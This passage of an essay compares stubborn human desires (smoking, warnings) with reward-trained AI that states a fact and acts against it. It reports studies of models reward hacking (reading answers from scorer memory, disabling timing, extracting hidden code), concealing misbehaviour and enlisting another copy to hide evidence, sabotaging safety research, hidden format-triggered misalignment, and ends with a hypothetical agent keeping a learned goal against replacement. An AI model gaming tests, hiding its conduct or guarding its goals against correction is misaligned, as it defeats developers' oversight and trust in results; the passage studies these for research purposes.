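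Warnings may still change what drinkers intend. *The effectiveness and cost-effectiveness of population-level policies to reduce alcohol use*, a review of earlier reviews, describes one that linked mandatory warnings to changes in people's intentions but not in their drinking. Webb and Sheeran's results would lead us to expect this pattern, but the earlier review had a high risk of bias. *Impacts of alcohol health warning labels in a real-world setting* describes a more realistic test planned by researchers in Barcelona. They will put stickers, some with a message about cancer, on the bottles and cans that shoppers have just bought, and survey the shoppers a week and a month later.

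Mass-media campaigns reach far more people, but their effect is harder to measure. Kite, Grunseit and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Traditional and New Media on Smoking Intentions and Behaviors*, surveyed people after each burst of advertising in a Tasmanian campaign. If smokers who remember an advert in such surveys are more likely to try to quit, this may be because they were already thinking about quitting and so paid more attention to the advert. *A Scoping Review of Tobacco Control Health Communication in Africa* describes many studies that linked campaigns to attempts to quit. In one, cigarette consumption fell after a national campaign, but cigarette taxes had risen too.

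### The long fall in smoking

The history of smoking is the best reason to think that information can change behaviour more than these trials suggest. Britain's Royal College of Physicians reported in 1962 that smoking causes lung cancer, and the US Surgeon General did so in 1964. More than 40 per cent of American adults smoked in the mid-1960s, but by the early 2020s about 11 per cent did. This decline very probably would not have happened if nobody had found out that cigarettes kill people.

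Recent trials test the effect of one more warning, so a small effect in them is compatible with a large effect from the original news that smoking is dangerous. Almost everyone who sees a warning on a pack today has known of the danger for years, whereas it was new to many smokers in the 1960s. Under the Rescorla-Wagner rule, people should learn little from a message they already expect.

But much else changed over the same decades. Governments raised taxes, banned advertising and prohibited smoking in workplaces and restaurants, and smoking became less respectable. Albarracín and colleagues found that material incentives, social support and easier access to a behaviour change what people do more than most other social measures, so price and convenience probably account for part of the fall in smoking. Randomised trials can separate the effect of information from these influences, because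 everyone in a trial faces the same taxes and laws. However, they test small additions to what people know, over weeks or months, and the national statistics that cover the whole change can't isolate its causes.

British doctors learned early about the risk of smoking and gave it up faster than the general public, though both groups paid the same tax on cigarettes. This is good evidence that knowing the risk helped people quit, but doctors also saw patients dying of lung cancer and may have felt embarrassed to smoke in front of them.

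Health information also reduced smoking indirectly, through taxes and bans that voters and legislators accepted largely because they had learned that smoking was harmful. If a smoker stopped because her office banned cigarettes, medical research was part of the cause, even though it may not have weakened her wish to smoke.

A fall in the number of smokers does not show how many people stopped wanting to smoke. Many of today's non-smokers never started, so they had no craving that health information could remove. Some people who quit lost interest in cigarettes, while others went on wanting them for years.

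### Whether the desire conflicts with the facts

Some people who smoke despite the warnings accept the risk for the sake of the pleasure, so their desire to smoke is not one that resists known facts.

Other smokers care less about harm the further away it is. Suppose that a year of smoking is worth 1 to someone, that she expects it to cost her 10 in 30 years' time, and that she gives each year 10 per cent less weight than the year before. The harm then counts for:

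10 × 0.9³⁰ = 0.42

A smoker who knows the health risks may still think smoking is worthwhile because she cares little about her future. We may think her foolish for caring so little, but her beliefs about tobacco are correct.

Some smokers accept that cigarettes kill many people but assume that smoking won't kill them. Their desire to smoke is consistent with what they believe about their own risk, even if that belief is false. A smoker who already knew everything on a warning label learns nothing from it, so her unchanged behaviour is weak evidence of how she would respond to a new fact.

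By contrast, a smoker who intends to quit and then lights a cigarette has acted against her own judgement of what is best overall. But her desire is not recalcitrant if she still sees something good in the cigarette, as Strong's participants did. Before the pictures appeared, they agreed on average that their cigarettes were satisfying, tasted good and relieved their craving.

Few of these studies measured desire in any form. The Cochrane review covers what people selected, bought and ate. Hollands and colleagues also looked at motivation to change, but someone can be determined to quit and still crave a cigarette. Strong's questions are more relevant, though they concern the last cigarette rather than the wish for the next one. Even the question about craving asked whether the cigarette had relieved it, not how strong it had been. *Effects of Pictorial Warning Labels for Cigarettes and Quit-Efficacy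 on Emotional Responses* describes a four-week trial with 244 smokers that likewise measured satisfaction as well as consumption.

A more recent experiment measured people's experience while they smoked. In *Waterpipe-specific pictorial health warning labels are effective in reducing subjective measures*, Shaukat, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) had 100 young waterpipe smokers abstain for 12 hours and then smoke as much as they liked for 45 minutes, once with pictorial warnings on the pipe and once without. The warnings made smoking less rewarding and reduced both puffing and exposure to toxic substances. But the participants could easily guess what the researchers hoped to find, and two sessions can't show whether the effect would last.

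Behaviour is a poor substitute for measures like these. In San Diego, smokers came to enjoy their cigarettes somewhat less but did not smoke fewer, so a study that only counted cigarettes would have missed the change. To learn whether health information weakens the desire to smoke, researchers would need to tell smokers a fact they did not know, then ask them over the following months how much they wanted to smoke.

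## Reward-trained AI systems that state a fact and act against it

Researchers can choose an AI system's training, record everything it receives, and make copies that are identical except for one fact. They can't control how a smoker came to like cigarettes or what she already knows about them. Some AI systems learn from reward, as the rats did, but can also answer questions about what they are doing.

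### How reward changes a network

A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, takes in text and calculates how likely each possible next word is. The calculation depends on billions of numbers called weights. Developers first set the weights by training the model to predict text that people have written. They may then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a scoring procedure gives the attempt a reward, and an algorithm adjusts the weights. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, set out the usual rules. In simplified form:

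change in weights = α × (r − b) × (the direction that makes this attempt more likely)

Here r is the reward, b is a baseline such as the average reward, and α is the learning rate. The difference r − b has much the same role as the prediction error in the Rescorla-Wagner rule.

Suppose that a model exploits a flaw in the scoring on 10 per cent of its attempts at a programming task and earns 1 each time. Its honest attempts earn 0.2 on average. The average reward is then:

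0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28

An exploit scores 0.72 above this baseline, so the update makes exploits more likely. A typical honest attempt scores 0.08 below it and becomes slightly less likely. Over many updates, the exploit becomes the most common behavior even if the developers didn't want it, because the update rule has no term for what they wanted.

A trained model can receive a new fact in its prompt, the text it reads before it answers, while its weights stay fixed. This resembles telling a person that the shocks are over. Developers can also change the weights by training the model further. If they put it back in the old situation and stop rewarding the old behaviour, the training resembles extinction.

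The comparison is inexact in several ways. A person who hears that the shocks are over can remember it the next day, but a new conversation removes whatever was only in the prompt, as Schulz and Scheuber (2026) point out in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* Developers can also train a model on documents that assert a fact, which differs from both instruction and extinction because it changes the weights without putting the model in the old situation. Extinction also requires the cue to appear. If the old situation never comes up in later training, the rule never penalises the old behaviour there, although changes made for other reasons may still affect it.

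### Game-playing agents that missed the coin

The first clear demonstrations that agents can learn the wrong goal from reward came from agents that play simple video games and have no language. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) used CoinRun, a game in which a character dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Only the coin earned points, 10 in all, and during training it was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents generally ran past it to the end, still dodging obstacles competently. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues a goal its designers didn't intend.

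An agent that runs to the right will hit some coins by accident. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent that had learned in training to do this got the coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, compared with 55.50 per cent for a baseline agent. The small advantage may have come from avoiding monsters and lava.

In another game, Langosco and colleagues rewarded agents only for opening chests, each of which used up one key. During training there were twice as many chests as keys. When the researchers reversed the proportions, half the keys were useless, but the agents acted as if they had come to want keys for their own sake, going out of their way to collect every key before opening the last chest.

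The CoinRun agents had one component that chose actions and another that estimated how much reward would follow. When the researchers let the agents pass through the wall at the end of the level, the estimate peaked just before the wall. Yet the agents kept running through the wall each of the 114 times they reached it. So a system's actions can conflict with its own estimate of value even when it has few if any beliefs.

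None of this is recalcitrance, because nothing in the agents' experience contradicted what they had learned. The coin had always been at the end of the level, so training gave them no way to tell which of the two was the goal. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2 per cent of training levels, agents pursued it far more reliably. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins scattered over the last fifth of the level later reached coins anywhere. More varied training prevented the mistake, but these experiments did not test whether it could correct an agent that had already made it.

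### Reasoning correctly and choosing otherwise

A language model can write out the relevant fact before it acts, so researchers can compare what it wrote with what it did. Schmied and colleagues gave models a game with several buttons, each paying random amounts around a hidden average. A player has to try each button enough times to find the best one. One standard algorithm scores each button by its average payout so far, plus a bonus if it has rarely been tried, and then presses the button with the highest score.

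The researchers told Gemma2 27B, a Google model with 27 billion weights, to write out this algorithm, calculate the scores and act on them. It played 64 games of 50 turns. In 87 per cent of its calculations it identified the right button. But even then it pressed that button only 21 per cent of the time, and 58 per cent of the time it pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried. (The paper's introduction gives the second figure as 64 per cent.)

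This gap between knowing and doing looks like acting against one's better judgement. Schmied and colleagues measured it before any training by reward on the game, so that training did not cause it. When they then trained two smaller versions by reward, the models explored more, and the researchers conclude that reward narrowed the gap. The large model also came close to the algorithm's performance once the researchers had every button tried at the start, so its main problem was that it explored too little.

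*PaperGuide* (2026) repeated the test with three buttons and smaller models. An ordinary model reasoned correctly on 13.7 per cent of turns and followed its correct reasoning 41.6 per cent of the time. A version trained to read research papers followed its correct reasoning 50.3 per cent of the time. Random presses would match the right answer a third of the time, so the ordinary model's reasoning seems to have had little influence on its choices, rather than a strong influence that some stored preference overcame.

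*Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (2026) found that the gap between reading a situation correctly and acting on it was the main source of error for every strong system it tested. Systems variously failed to combine facts, followed an irrelevant cue, or picked the wrong next step. One fast model read its situation almost perfectly. Giving it more facts did not help as much as naming the next sub-goal, which raised its score by 16 points.

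### Exploiting the scoring

Better evidence about reward comes from models that reward hack, which means they get a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI systems, describes this behaviour in tests of OpenAI's model o3. When asked to write a fast program, o3 wrote one that found the correct answer in the scoring system's memory, returned it, and disabled part of the timing.

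METR then asked o3 whether its plan adhered to the user's intention, and o3 answered "no" 10 times out of 10. But on some other tasks, it consistently answered that its exploits were what the user wanted.

o3 did this in only 0.7 per cent of runs on one large set of tasks, but on one task from another set it eventually did so in every run. METR suggests that o3 did it more often on the second set because it could see the whole scoring function, or because the tasks were harder. People who attempted METR's tasks could earn money for high scores, but METR knew of only one who had cheated in this way.

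METR points out that o3 received no reward for its scores on these tests. Its behaviour therefore had to come from earlier training, where METR infers that exploits had been rewarded. In this respect o3 resembles a rat that presses a lever when no food is coming. But nobody had made the outcome worthless to o3, so its persistence does not show that it acted out of habit.

A year later, METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer OpenAI model, and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR estimates how long a task a model can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so often that this estimate was unreliable. It was about 11 hours when exploits counted as failures and more than 270 hours when they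 counted as successes.

METR mentions that GPT-5.6 Sol concealed misbehaviour, and that incidents OpenAI shared included attempts to get another copy of the model to hide evidence. This concealment suggests that the model had some information about what people would object to. However, METR does not report asking the model what users would have wanted, and a direct answer about a particular plan would be stronger evidence.

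### Telling a model not to cheat

METR also added four different instructions to the prompt for one of its tasks and ran o3 20 times with each. Telling o3 to solve the task as intended, or not to cheat, made almost no difference, and it still planned an exploit in most runs. When the prompt presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, o3 planned an exploit in 14 of 20 runs. Twenty runs are too few to detect a modest reduction, and METR concedes that the stakes probably looked contrived.

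An instruction not to cheat both commands the model and informs it of what the user wants. If o3 already had that information, as its answers suggest, the instruction may have added little to it, just as the warning on a cigarette packet adds little for a smoker who has known the danger for years.

Instructions worked much better in an experiment in *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026). Training Qwen3-4B, a small model, on examples of complying with harmful requests raised its compliance from 0 to 100 per cent. An instruction to refuse such requests lowered this to 26.2 per cent, whereas the original model stayed at 0 with the same instruction. An instruction to comply raised the original model's rate only to 76.1 per cent. Training can therefore make both good and bad behaviour resist instructions.

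These percentages resemble the results of experiments in which people kept part of their startle response after being told that no more shocks would come. The instruction removed most, but not all, of the trained behaviour. However, the model learned from examples, not reward, and nobody asked it whether it accepted the instruction.

The prompt used in training seems to affect how far a learned behaviour spreads to other prompts. Zhao and colleagues trained 120 versions of two models on four behaviours, including reward hacking, each with one of 15 prompts. The more a prompt shifted the model's internal activity away from its default state, the more the behaviour depended on that prompt (correlations of 0.72 and 0.59 for the two models). In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two small models exploited a loophole nearly 100 per cent of the time when the prompt included a hint used in training, but almost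 never when the researchers removed the hint, so the tendency was hardly a lasting desire. By contrast, behaviour learned under an ordinary prompt, such as one describing a helpful assistant, tends to appear whatever the prompt.

Zhao and colleagues used this finding to limit what a model learns from reward. During reward training, they penalized the model for changing its behaviour in a reference state. This cut reward hacking from between 42 and 55 per cent to at most 0.2 per cent under every prompt they tested, and the model kept its accuracy gains.

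### Describing the exploit as permitted

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reported that learning to exploit scoring, or "reward hack", can change a model's behaviour well beyond programming. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) describes how models that learned to do this went on to sabotage safety research and reason about harmful goals in other settings. Researchers call such broad bad behaviour misalignment. When the prompt during training described exploits as acceptable, the models still learned to exploit but mostly did not develop this broader misalignment.

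The reframing changed what else the models learned along with the exploit, without weakening the exploit. Similarly, people revise their opinion of a man who broke a window once they hear that the house was on fire. But Mann and Ferguson's participants reinterpreted something they had already learned, whereas the models had the reframing in their prompts as they learned.

Jose and Stastny tested whether the timing and method of the reframing matter. They trained Meta's Llama-3.3-70B on 103 programming problems whose tests were deliberately wrong, so exploits were the easy way to pass. Without reframing, the model learned to exploit the tests nearly every time and became more misaligned. When a prompt described exploits as acceptable, it exploited the tests just as readily but scored about as low on misalignment as models that had never learned to exploit them.

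They then trained the same idea into the model's weights before reward training, using about 56,000 invented documents which explained that exploits help developers find and fix flaws. This succeeded by every test of belief. The model described reward hacking favourably, maintained this view when challenged in debate, and approved more of its own exploits. Yet after reward training it was more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents, scoring 0.37 to 0.55 across runs on a combined measure, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the others. The reframing prompt still helped the models trained on the documents, although one version worked unreliably.

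The same claim therefore had opposite effects depending on how the model received it. Jose and Stastny suggest that the documents could not override the association between cheating and bad character the model had already learned from ordinary text. In a further test, they used documents to link reward hacking with particular ethical stances, a connection that did not conflict with what the models had already learned. The models acquired those stances after learning to hack.

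This is some of the best evidence that a model can endorse a statement when questioned without the statement guiding what it learns. But the documents had already raised one measure of misalignment before reward training began, so they may have done harm themselves. The prompt's benefit is also somewhat uncertain, because Jose and Stastny cite a replication by Golechha and colleagues that found no benefit in the models it tested.

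### Whether later training removes a tendency

If further training works like extinction, it may leave the old behaviour intact and recoverable. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) tested this with OpenAI's GPT-4o. The researchers trained it to write programs with security flaws without warning users about them, which makes models give harmful answers to unrelated questions, such as how to make money quickly. They then trained it on up to 10,000 examples of helpful conversation. Its harmful answers to ordinary questions almost disappeared, but they were about ten times as common when the prompt asked for answers in the format of a computer program.

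Such answers were ten times as common but still made up only 0.41 per cent of the total, and most were to two of the eight questions. The original model never gave such answers, so the later training had removed nearly all of the behaviour, but not all of it.

Mixing good and bad examples in one round of training hid far more of the harmful behaviour. When 90 per cent of the examples were flawed programs and the rest helpful conversation, GPT-4o gave harmful answers to fewer than 0.4 per cent of ordinary questions. With the programming format, the figure was 25 per cent. A test using only ordinary questions would have made the model look safe.

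Reframing during training can leave similar traces. Dubiński and colleagues used a dataset that trains GPT-4.1 to identify as Hitler when a prompt asks for a particular format. Without reframing, the model did so 31 per cent of the time. When training prompts told it to adopt an unexpected character in role play, most versions later identified as Hitler rarely or never. But restoring that prompt made nearly all their answers name Hitler, and a prompt telling the model never to adopt unexpected characters often had the same effect. The wording seems to have mattered more than the meaning, as it did for people who avoided sugar labelled "not poison".

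These experiments trained models on fixed examples, whereas reward training uses the model's own attempts. Dubiński and colleagues came closer to reward training by training GPT-4.1 on its own answers to a trivia task. After this, only the exact training prompt still produced harmful answers, at a rate of 11.6 per cent instead of 21.6. Anthropic's study used reward, and Dubiński and colleagues report that it also found misalignment that persisted after later conversational training, but only in some contexts.

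The return of these behaviours resembles the renewal of an extinguished fear. However, the helpful conversations were a general collection and may not have included prompts like the ones that brought the behaviour back. Much of that training may have been like treating a fear of spiders by showing the patient harmless dogs. A closer test of extinction would return the model to the programming tasks, reward only sound programs, and then change the prompt to see whether the old behaviour returns.

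### Other explanations for the conflict

On some tasks, the models clearly misjudged what people wanted, since o3 reliably answered that its exploits fitted the user's intention. METR also considers that a model might treat a test as a game in which unconventional solutions are part of the challenge. But misjudgment doesn't explain the plan that o3 said didn't fit the user's intention 10 times out of 10, unless o3 misjudged the task while planning and judged it correctly afterwards.

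That is possible because the question came after the plan. Asking whether a plan respects the user's wishes may prompt a model to compare the two for the first time. Its answer would then show that it could recognise the conflict, but not that it did so while choosing the plan. A better test would put the question to identical copies of the model before they plan. It would also include honest plans, to check that the models don't disown every plan they are asked about. OpenAI's o3 approved of some exploits, which counts against that last worry.

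A model's answer may also just continue the text, without reporting anything that guides its behaviour. Schulz and Scheuber examined an experiment in which GPT-4's score on an anxiety questionnaire rose after it read about traumatic events and fell after a relaxation exercise. They asked three models from other companies to predict how a person would score after reading the same texts, and all three predicted the rise and fall. So GPT-4's answers can't show that it had anything like anxiety. Similarly, most readers of o3's plan would say that it broke the rules. In *Shallow Beliefs*, a model that had absorbed a set of documents endorsed a claim that did not shape its later learning as expected, which raises the same doubt.

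The third possibility is that a model lacks the skill to do what it correctly describes. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a model may write a correct algorithm and then fail to carry it out, a problem that disappears when an external program runs the algorithm. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), a model moving through a grid correctly reported that a direction was blocked and then chose it, but the paper gives only three examples. The researchers' estimates of which positions the model preferred predicted only 45.2 per cent of its moves after it had reasoned. Such a model seems more confused than committed to another goal.

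*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out that consistent failure may reflect limited ability rather than the absence of a goal. Langosco and colleagues proposed distinguishing the two by calculating whether a system's movements fit the pursuit of some goal better than a fixed, aimless procedure. In a small grid, this method gave a 0.9999 probability that an agent that went to its goal's old location was pursuing a goal, and a 0.07 probability for an agent that got stuck. The calculation is impractical for a large language model.

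Lack of skill explains the button-pressing results well but METR's poorly, because finding an answer inside a scoring system takes considerable skill. The task may have been too hard for o3 to do honestly, which would explain why it looked for another way to score, but it could still have submitted its best honest attempt.

### A devaluation test for a language model

None of these studies made an outcome worthless and checked whether a model kept acting to get it. Schulz and Scheuber describe how to do this. Researchers would train a model to respond to several cues, with each response earning a different outcome. They would train one copy briefly and an identical copy at length. They would then devalue one outcome, either by telling both copies it was now worthless or by setting its reward to zero in a separate phase. They would test both copies without feedback and check whether each could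 still identify which response earned which outcome.

The separate phase must not include the trained response, or the phase would simply extinguish that response. The two ways of devaluing the outcome correspond to the two ways a model receives facts, so a difference between their effects would be informative.

Experiments on language models need a control that experiments on rats do not, because a model's training text includes descriptions of habits and addiction that it might imitate. Schulz and Scheuber propose giving a copy of the model that has not had the reward training a full written description of that training. If the copy also kept responding for the worthless outcome, the description alone could explain the result. They also propose switching off the part of the network that links cues directly to responses, if researchers can find one, to see whether the model stops responding.

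Schulz and Scheuber present this as a proposal, and no published run of it is known. They reviewed 43 studies that applied psychiatric ideas to machines or induced comparable states in them. None of the studies of models trained on text used such an untrained copy. No study that described a language model's state in psychiatric terms produced that state purely through the results of the model's own actions.

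In a simpler version that tests cheating directly, researchers could tell a model like o3 that nobody will use or record its score, confirm that it can repeat this, and see whether it still exploits the scoring. If it stopped, it had been pursuing the score as a means to something else. If it continued, it might be acting from habit, or it might have come to pursue a passing score for its own sake, in which case that fact would not conflict with its goal.

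## Whether a unified reasoner would be free of such conflicts

The language models in these experiments sometimes acted against facts they could state, but more advanced systems may not. One argument for this is that human minds contain parts that can't use everything the person knows. A woman keeps fearing a dog she knows is harmless because whatever produces her fear has no access to that knowledge. On this view, an advanced AI system would reason as a single whole, so each of its goals would respond to everything it knew, and human phobias and cravings would be no evidence of how it would behave.

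This argument assumes that human desires and emotions persist against known facts because parts of the mind are closed off from the rest, and that nothing in an advanced AI system would have the same effect. Even if both assumptions are true, it doesn't follow that the system would give up its goals as it learned more.

### Fodor's modules

The philosopher Jerry Fodor made the idea of closed-off mental parts, or modules, famous in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009), he listed nine marks of a module, including speed, automatic operation and a narrow subject matter. A module need not have all nine, but it more or less has to be encapsulated, meaning that it can use only its inputs and whatever information it stores itself. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their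 ends, even to someone who has just measured them.

Fodor thought that perception and language were modular, but that the systems people use to form beliefs and make decisions were not. On his view, then, human reasoning is already fairly unified. The contrast with AI requires fear and craving to work more like perception than like reasoning. (Later theorists such as Peter Carruthers argued that reasoning consists of modules too, though they had a looser kind of module in mind.)

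Many learned fears do not meet Fodor's standard for encapsulation. When experimenters announce that the shocks are over, most of a newly learned fear usually disappears at once, which could not happen if the system producing it were fully encapsulated. At most, part of the fear is encapsulated, such as the startle that outlasted the announcement in some experiments or the amygdala response that Atlas and colleagues recorded.

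A perception or fear that persists when a person learns a contrary fact can still change over a longer period. Adults in some hunter-gatherer groups in the Kalahari are nearly immune to the Müller-Lyer illusion, which suggests that experience affects whether people see it, though perhaps only experience in childhood. Exposure therapy seems to change some fears in adults that facts alone do not.

### What theories of recalcitrant emotion imply

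Philosophers disagree about what a recalcitrant emotion is, and only some of their theories involve a closed-off part.

According to judgement theories, fearing a dog is at least partly judging it to be dangerous. Someone who fears a dog she considers harmless would therefore hold two contradictory judgements. Most philosophers find this implausible, and Grzankowski adds that it would make recalcitrant emotions rarer than they are, because people usually revise their judgements easily. If judgement theories were true, a mind that never contradicted itself would have no recalcitrant emotions.

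Beliefs can be stubborn as well as emotions. Pendoley (2023), in *Stubborn emotions, stubborn beliefs*, cites psychological studies in which people held on to discredited information, and argues that emotions usually follow changes in belief. Some philosophers explain stubborn beliefs by saying that people keep their beliefs in separate fragments and do not always compare them. An AI system without emotions could have the same problem.

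Perceptual theories compare fear to an illusion, which can persist because it is an appearance the person need not accept. Grzankowski objects that there is something wrong with fearing what one judges to be safe, but not with seeing an illusion. If the comparison to illusions is right, unified reasoning would not be enough to prevent such conflicts. A system that received its appraisals from a separate component could reason perfectly about them and still receive false alarms, unless it could retrain the component.

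Michael Brady faults such fears for holding a person's attention on the dog and inclining her to accept an appraisal she has already rejected, which wastes effort on a question she has settled. Grzankowski replies that the Müller-Lyer lines also incline us to believe they differ in length. Brady thinks illusions are different because they do not hold our attention against our will. If he is right, recalcitrance could occur in any system whose alarms redirect its attention automatically.

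Grzankowski's own, simpler account is that fear is appropriate only if its object is dangerous, so when someone fears a dog and judges it harmless, either the fear or the judgment must be wrong. This explains why the combination is a mistake but not what causes it, so it leaves open whether a unified reasoner would be free of such conflicts.

Gendler (2007), in *Alief and Belief*, proposes a further mental state, alief, to explain why people act against what they believe. An alief is a linked representation, feeling and readiness to act, which a person's surroundings can trigger automatically. Gendler uses it to explain why some visitors to a glass walkway 4,000 feet above the floor of the Grand Canyon cling to the side, even though they would not have stepped onto it unless they believed it was safe.

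Aliefs don't have to involve fear. Gendler once left her wallet at home and borrowed cash from a friend. While explaining to him that she didn't have her wallet, she searched her bag for it so that she could put the money away. Her habit of putting money in a wallet had started even though she knew the wallet wasn't there. Humans can't have evolved a module for wallets, so ordinary learning seems enough to produce this kind of conflict.

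In *How is recalcitrant emotion possible?*, Benbaji compares recalcitrant emotion to weakness of will, in which someone acts for a reason she considers weaker than another. On this account, a unified reasoner with no separate parts can have a recalcitrant fear by responding to the weaker reason. A perfectly rational agent would avoid such fears because it would weigh its reasons properly, which requires more than being unified.

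Majeed's theory is closest to the argument about AI. In a post on the cognitive-science blog iCog, he suggests that emotions are recalcitrant to the extent that they are cognitively impenetrable, meaning that the person's relevant beliefs cannot affect them. He draws on the philosopher Paul Griffiths, who held that fast responses such as fear, anger and disgust can occur without the process that forms beliefs. The same emotions can arise from thinking, and Majeed cites an experiment by McRae and colleagues (2012) in which reappraisal was better at reducing emotions that began with thoughts than those that began with perceptions.

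Because impenetrability comes in degrees, this theory fits the partial effect of announcements better than full encapsulation does. But how an emotion begins can't be the only thing that matters, because in Hugdahl's experiment, people who had acquired a fear of snakes or spiders only from a spoken warning still showed some of it after a spoken assurance.

### Values stored apart from knowledge

The main reply to the argument about AI is that a learner without modules can still have such conflicts if it stores values separately from knowledge. A rat that relies on stored values keeps pressing a lever for food that now disgusts it. Any system that can't recalculate everything before each decision, including an artificial one, has a reason to rely on stored values too.

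A more capable system could recalculate its stored values more often, or notice when one was out of date. So the reply shows that an AI system could have such conflicts, but not that every advanced system would.

Current language models seem to keep related information partly separate. Jose and Stastny's model, for instance, endorsed a claim that did not shape its later learning as expected. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) investigated such a separation inside several models. A chat model receives the user's request followed by fixed text that marks its end. At the end of the request, the model's internal activity varied with whether the request was harmful, and at the end of the fixed text, it varied with whether the model was going to refuse. These two signals were not always strongly correlated.

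When the researchers left out the fixed text, Llama 3 8B refused 58.9 per cent of harmful requests instead of 96 per cent, and Llama 2 7B refused 85.3 per cent instead of 100. But leaving it out also puts a model in an unfamiliar situation, which might lower refusals for other reasons. The researchers ran a stronger test by altering the models' activity directly. In a task designed to distinguish harmfulness from refusal, strengthening the signal for one had the opposite effect on the models' answers to strengthening the signal for the other.

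Strengthening the harmfulness signal could also make a model refuse, so the signal and refusal are separate but connected. Similarly, a person's knowledge of danger usually governs her fear, though refusing a request is not a desire. The models were small, and larger ones may connect the signal to refusal more reliably.

### Whether capable models have coherent preferences

If models become more unified as they become more capable, their preferences should become more consistent with one another. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose between many pairs of outcomes. They then tried to fit each model's choices with a utility function, which assigns every outcome a number so that the model chooses the outcome with the higher number. They reported that more capable models had more consistent preferences, in that their choices fitted such a function better.

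Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested this more strictly in *Incoherent Values?*. A model that prefers A to B should also prefer an improved version of A to B. They wrote seven versions of each of 100 statements, ordered from least to most desirable, and asked models to choose between each version and 30 unrelated statements. A coherent model should choose each version at least as often as the less desirable one before it. On average, models kept the whole sequence in order only 59.5 per cent of the time. Scores ranged from 10.1 per cent for a model without chat training to 80.1 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning.

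When the models compared two versions of the same statement directly, they agreed with the intended order 97.3 per cent of the time. They could evidently tell which version was better, but their other choices did not reliably reflect this.

This measure is strict, because a sequence of seven versions fails if any of its six steps goes the wrong way. If a model got each step right 92 per cent of the time, and the steps were independent, it would keep the whole sequence in order with a probability of:

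0.92⁶ = 0.61

An average of 59.5 per cent is therefore compatible with mostly orderly preferences. The measure can also overstate how orderly preferences are, because a model passes if its choices never change. Opus 4.6's choices changed little as the statements improved, so its high score may partly reflect insensitivity to those improvements.

Larger models were not consistently more coherent. Without reasoning, the smallest version of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 25.3 per cent, the middle one 54.1 and the largest 41.3. With reasoning, they scored 58.2, 74.3 and 58.6. These gains somewhat support the idea that reasoning makes a system's values more coherent, but reasoning lowered the score of another model, GLM-4.5, from 79.5 to 70.7.

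*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) found that models' errors became less consistent the longer the models reasoned. The researchers divided each model's error into bias, the tendency to make the same mistake every time, and variance, the tendency to make different ones, and measured the share due to variance. As models grew larger, this share fell on easy questions but tended to rise on the hardest, although the second trend was noisy.

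Variance can make up a larger share of a model's error even as the model becomes more consistent. Suppose that bias contributes 0.30 and variance 0.10 to a small model's error, while a large model's figures are 0.04 and 0.06. Variance makes up 25 per cent of the small model's error and 60 per cent of the large model's, even though the large model varies less. Hägele and colleagues also studied mostly tasks with correct answers, so their results are better evidence about mistakes than about conflicting desires.

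In *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) report that most standard measures of consistency in Hägele's data improve as models get larger. They argue that models often give varying answers because a question is ambiguous or because they have no preference. To avoid this, they wrote 175 clear questions with high stakes or obvious answers, asked each one 20 times, and had another model sort the answers into incompatible positions. Leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic averaged the equivalent of only 1.06 positions per question.

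Models that the researchers had trained further on narrow material did much worse. One, trained on facts that matched Hitler's biography, was as likely to answer "Hitler" when a user asked "Who am I?" as when the user asked who the model was. This result is a reason to be cautious about the earlier experiments in which models trained on similar material seemed to adopt a new character. Those models may have learned to mention Hitler without acquiring anything as stable as his goals.

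A mind can give consistent answers without being unified. A man with a phobia may say that spiders are harmless every time someone asks him, then run from one. Graham and colleagues cite a study by Zhou and Ackerman (2026) in which models' stated preferences did not predict their behavior on real tasks. A test of unity would have to compare a model's answers with its behavior as well as with each other.

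### A unified agent with a final goal

Suppose a future system were completely unified, so that everything it knew could affect every decision. It would not fear a dog it knew to be harmless, and it would drop any instrumental desire that rested on a false belief.

A final goal, by contrast, would survive full knowledge without any internal conflict, making it a case of plain persistence. Suppose that training by reward has left the system wanting to collect stamps for their own sake. It then learns that its developers never intended this, that it wants stamps only because a flawed scoring procedure rewarded them, and that nobody else benefits from its collection. These facts could help it predict what the developers will do, but they don't contradict its desire for stamps. A belief that stamps please the developers would be false, but the system can want stamps without believing that.

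The system's knowledge could even help it protect the goal. Suppose it can replace its desire for stamps with a desire for coins, and predicts that it would then collect 900 coins and 10 stamps instead of 1,000 stamps and no coins. It has to decide using its current desire, which gives coins no value, so it keeps the desire for stamps. It would accept the change only if this led to more stamps, for instance because someone had promised to collect them in return.

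People sometimes lose final desires through causes unrelated to evidence, as Hubin's squeamish diner did. A system whose goals changed only in response to reasons would not lose them this way. A unified reasoner might therefore keep a goal learned from reward more reliably than a person would.

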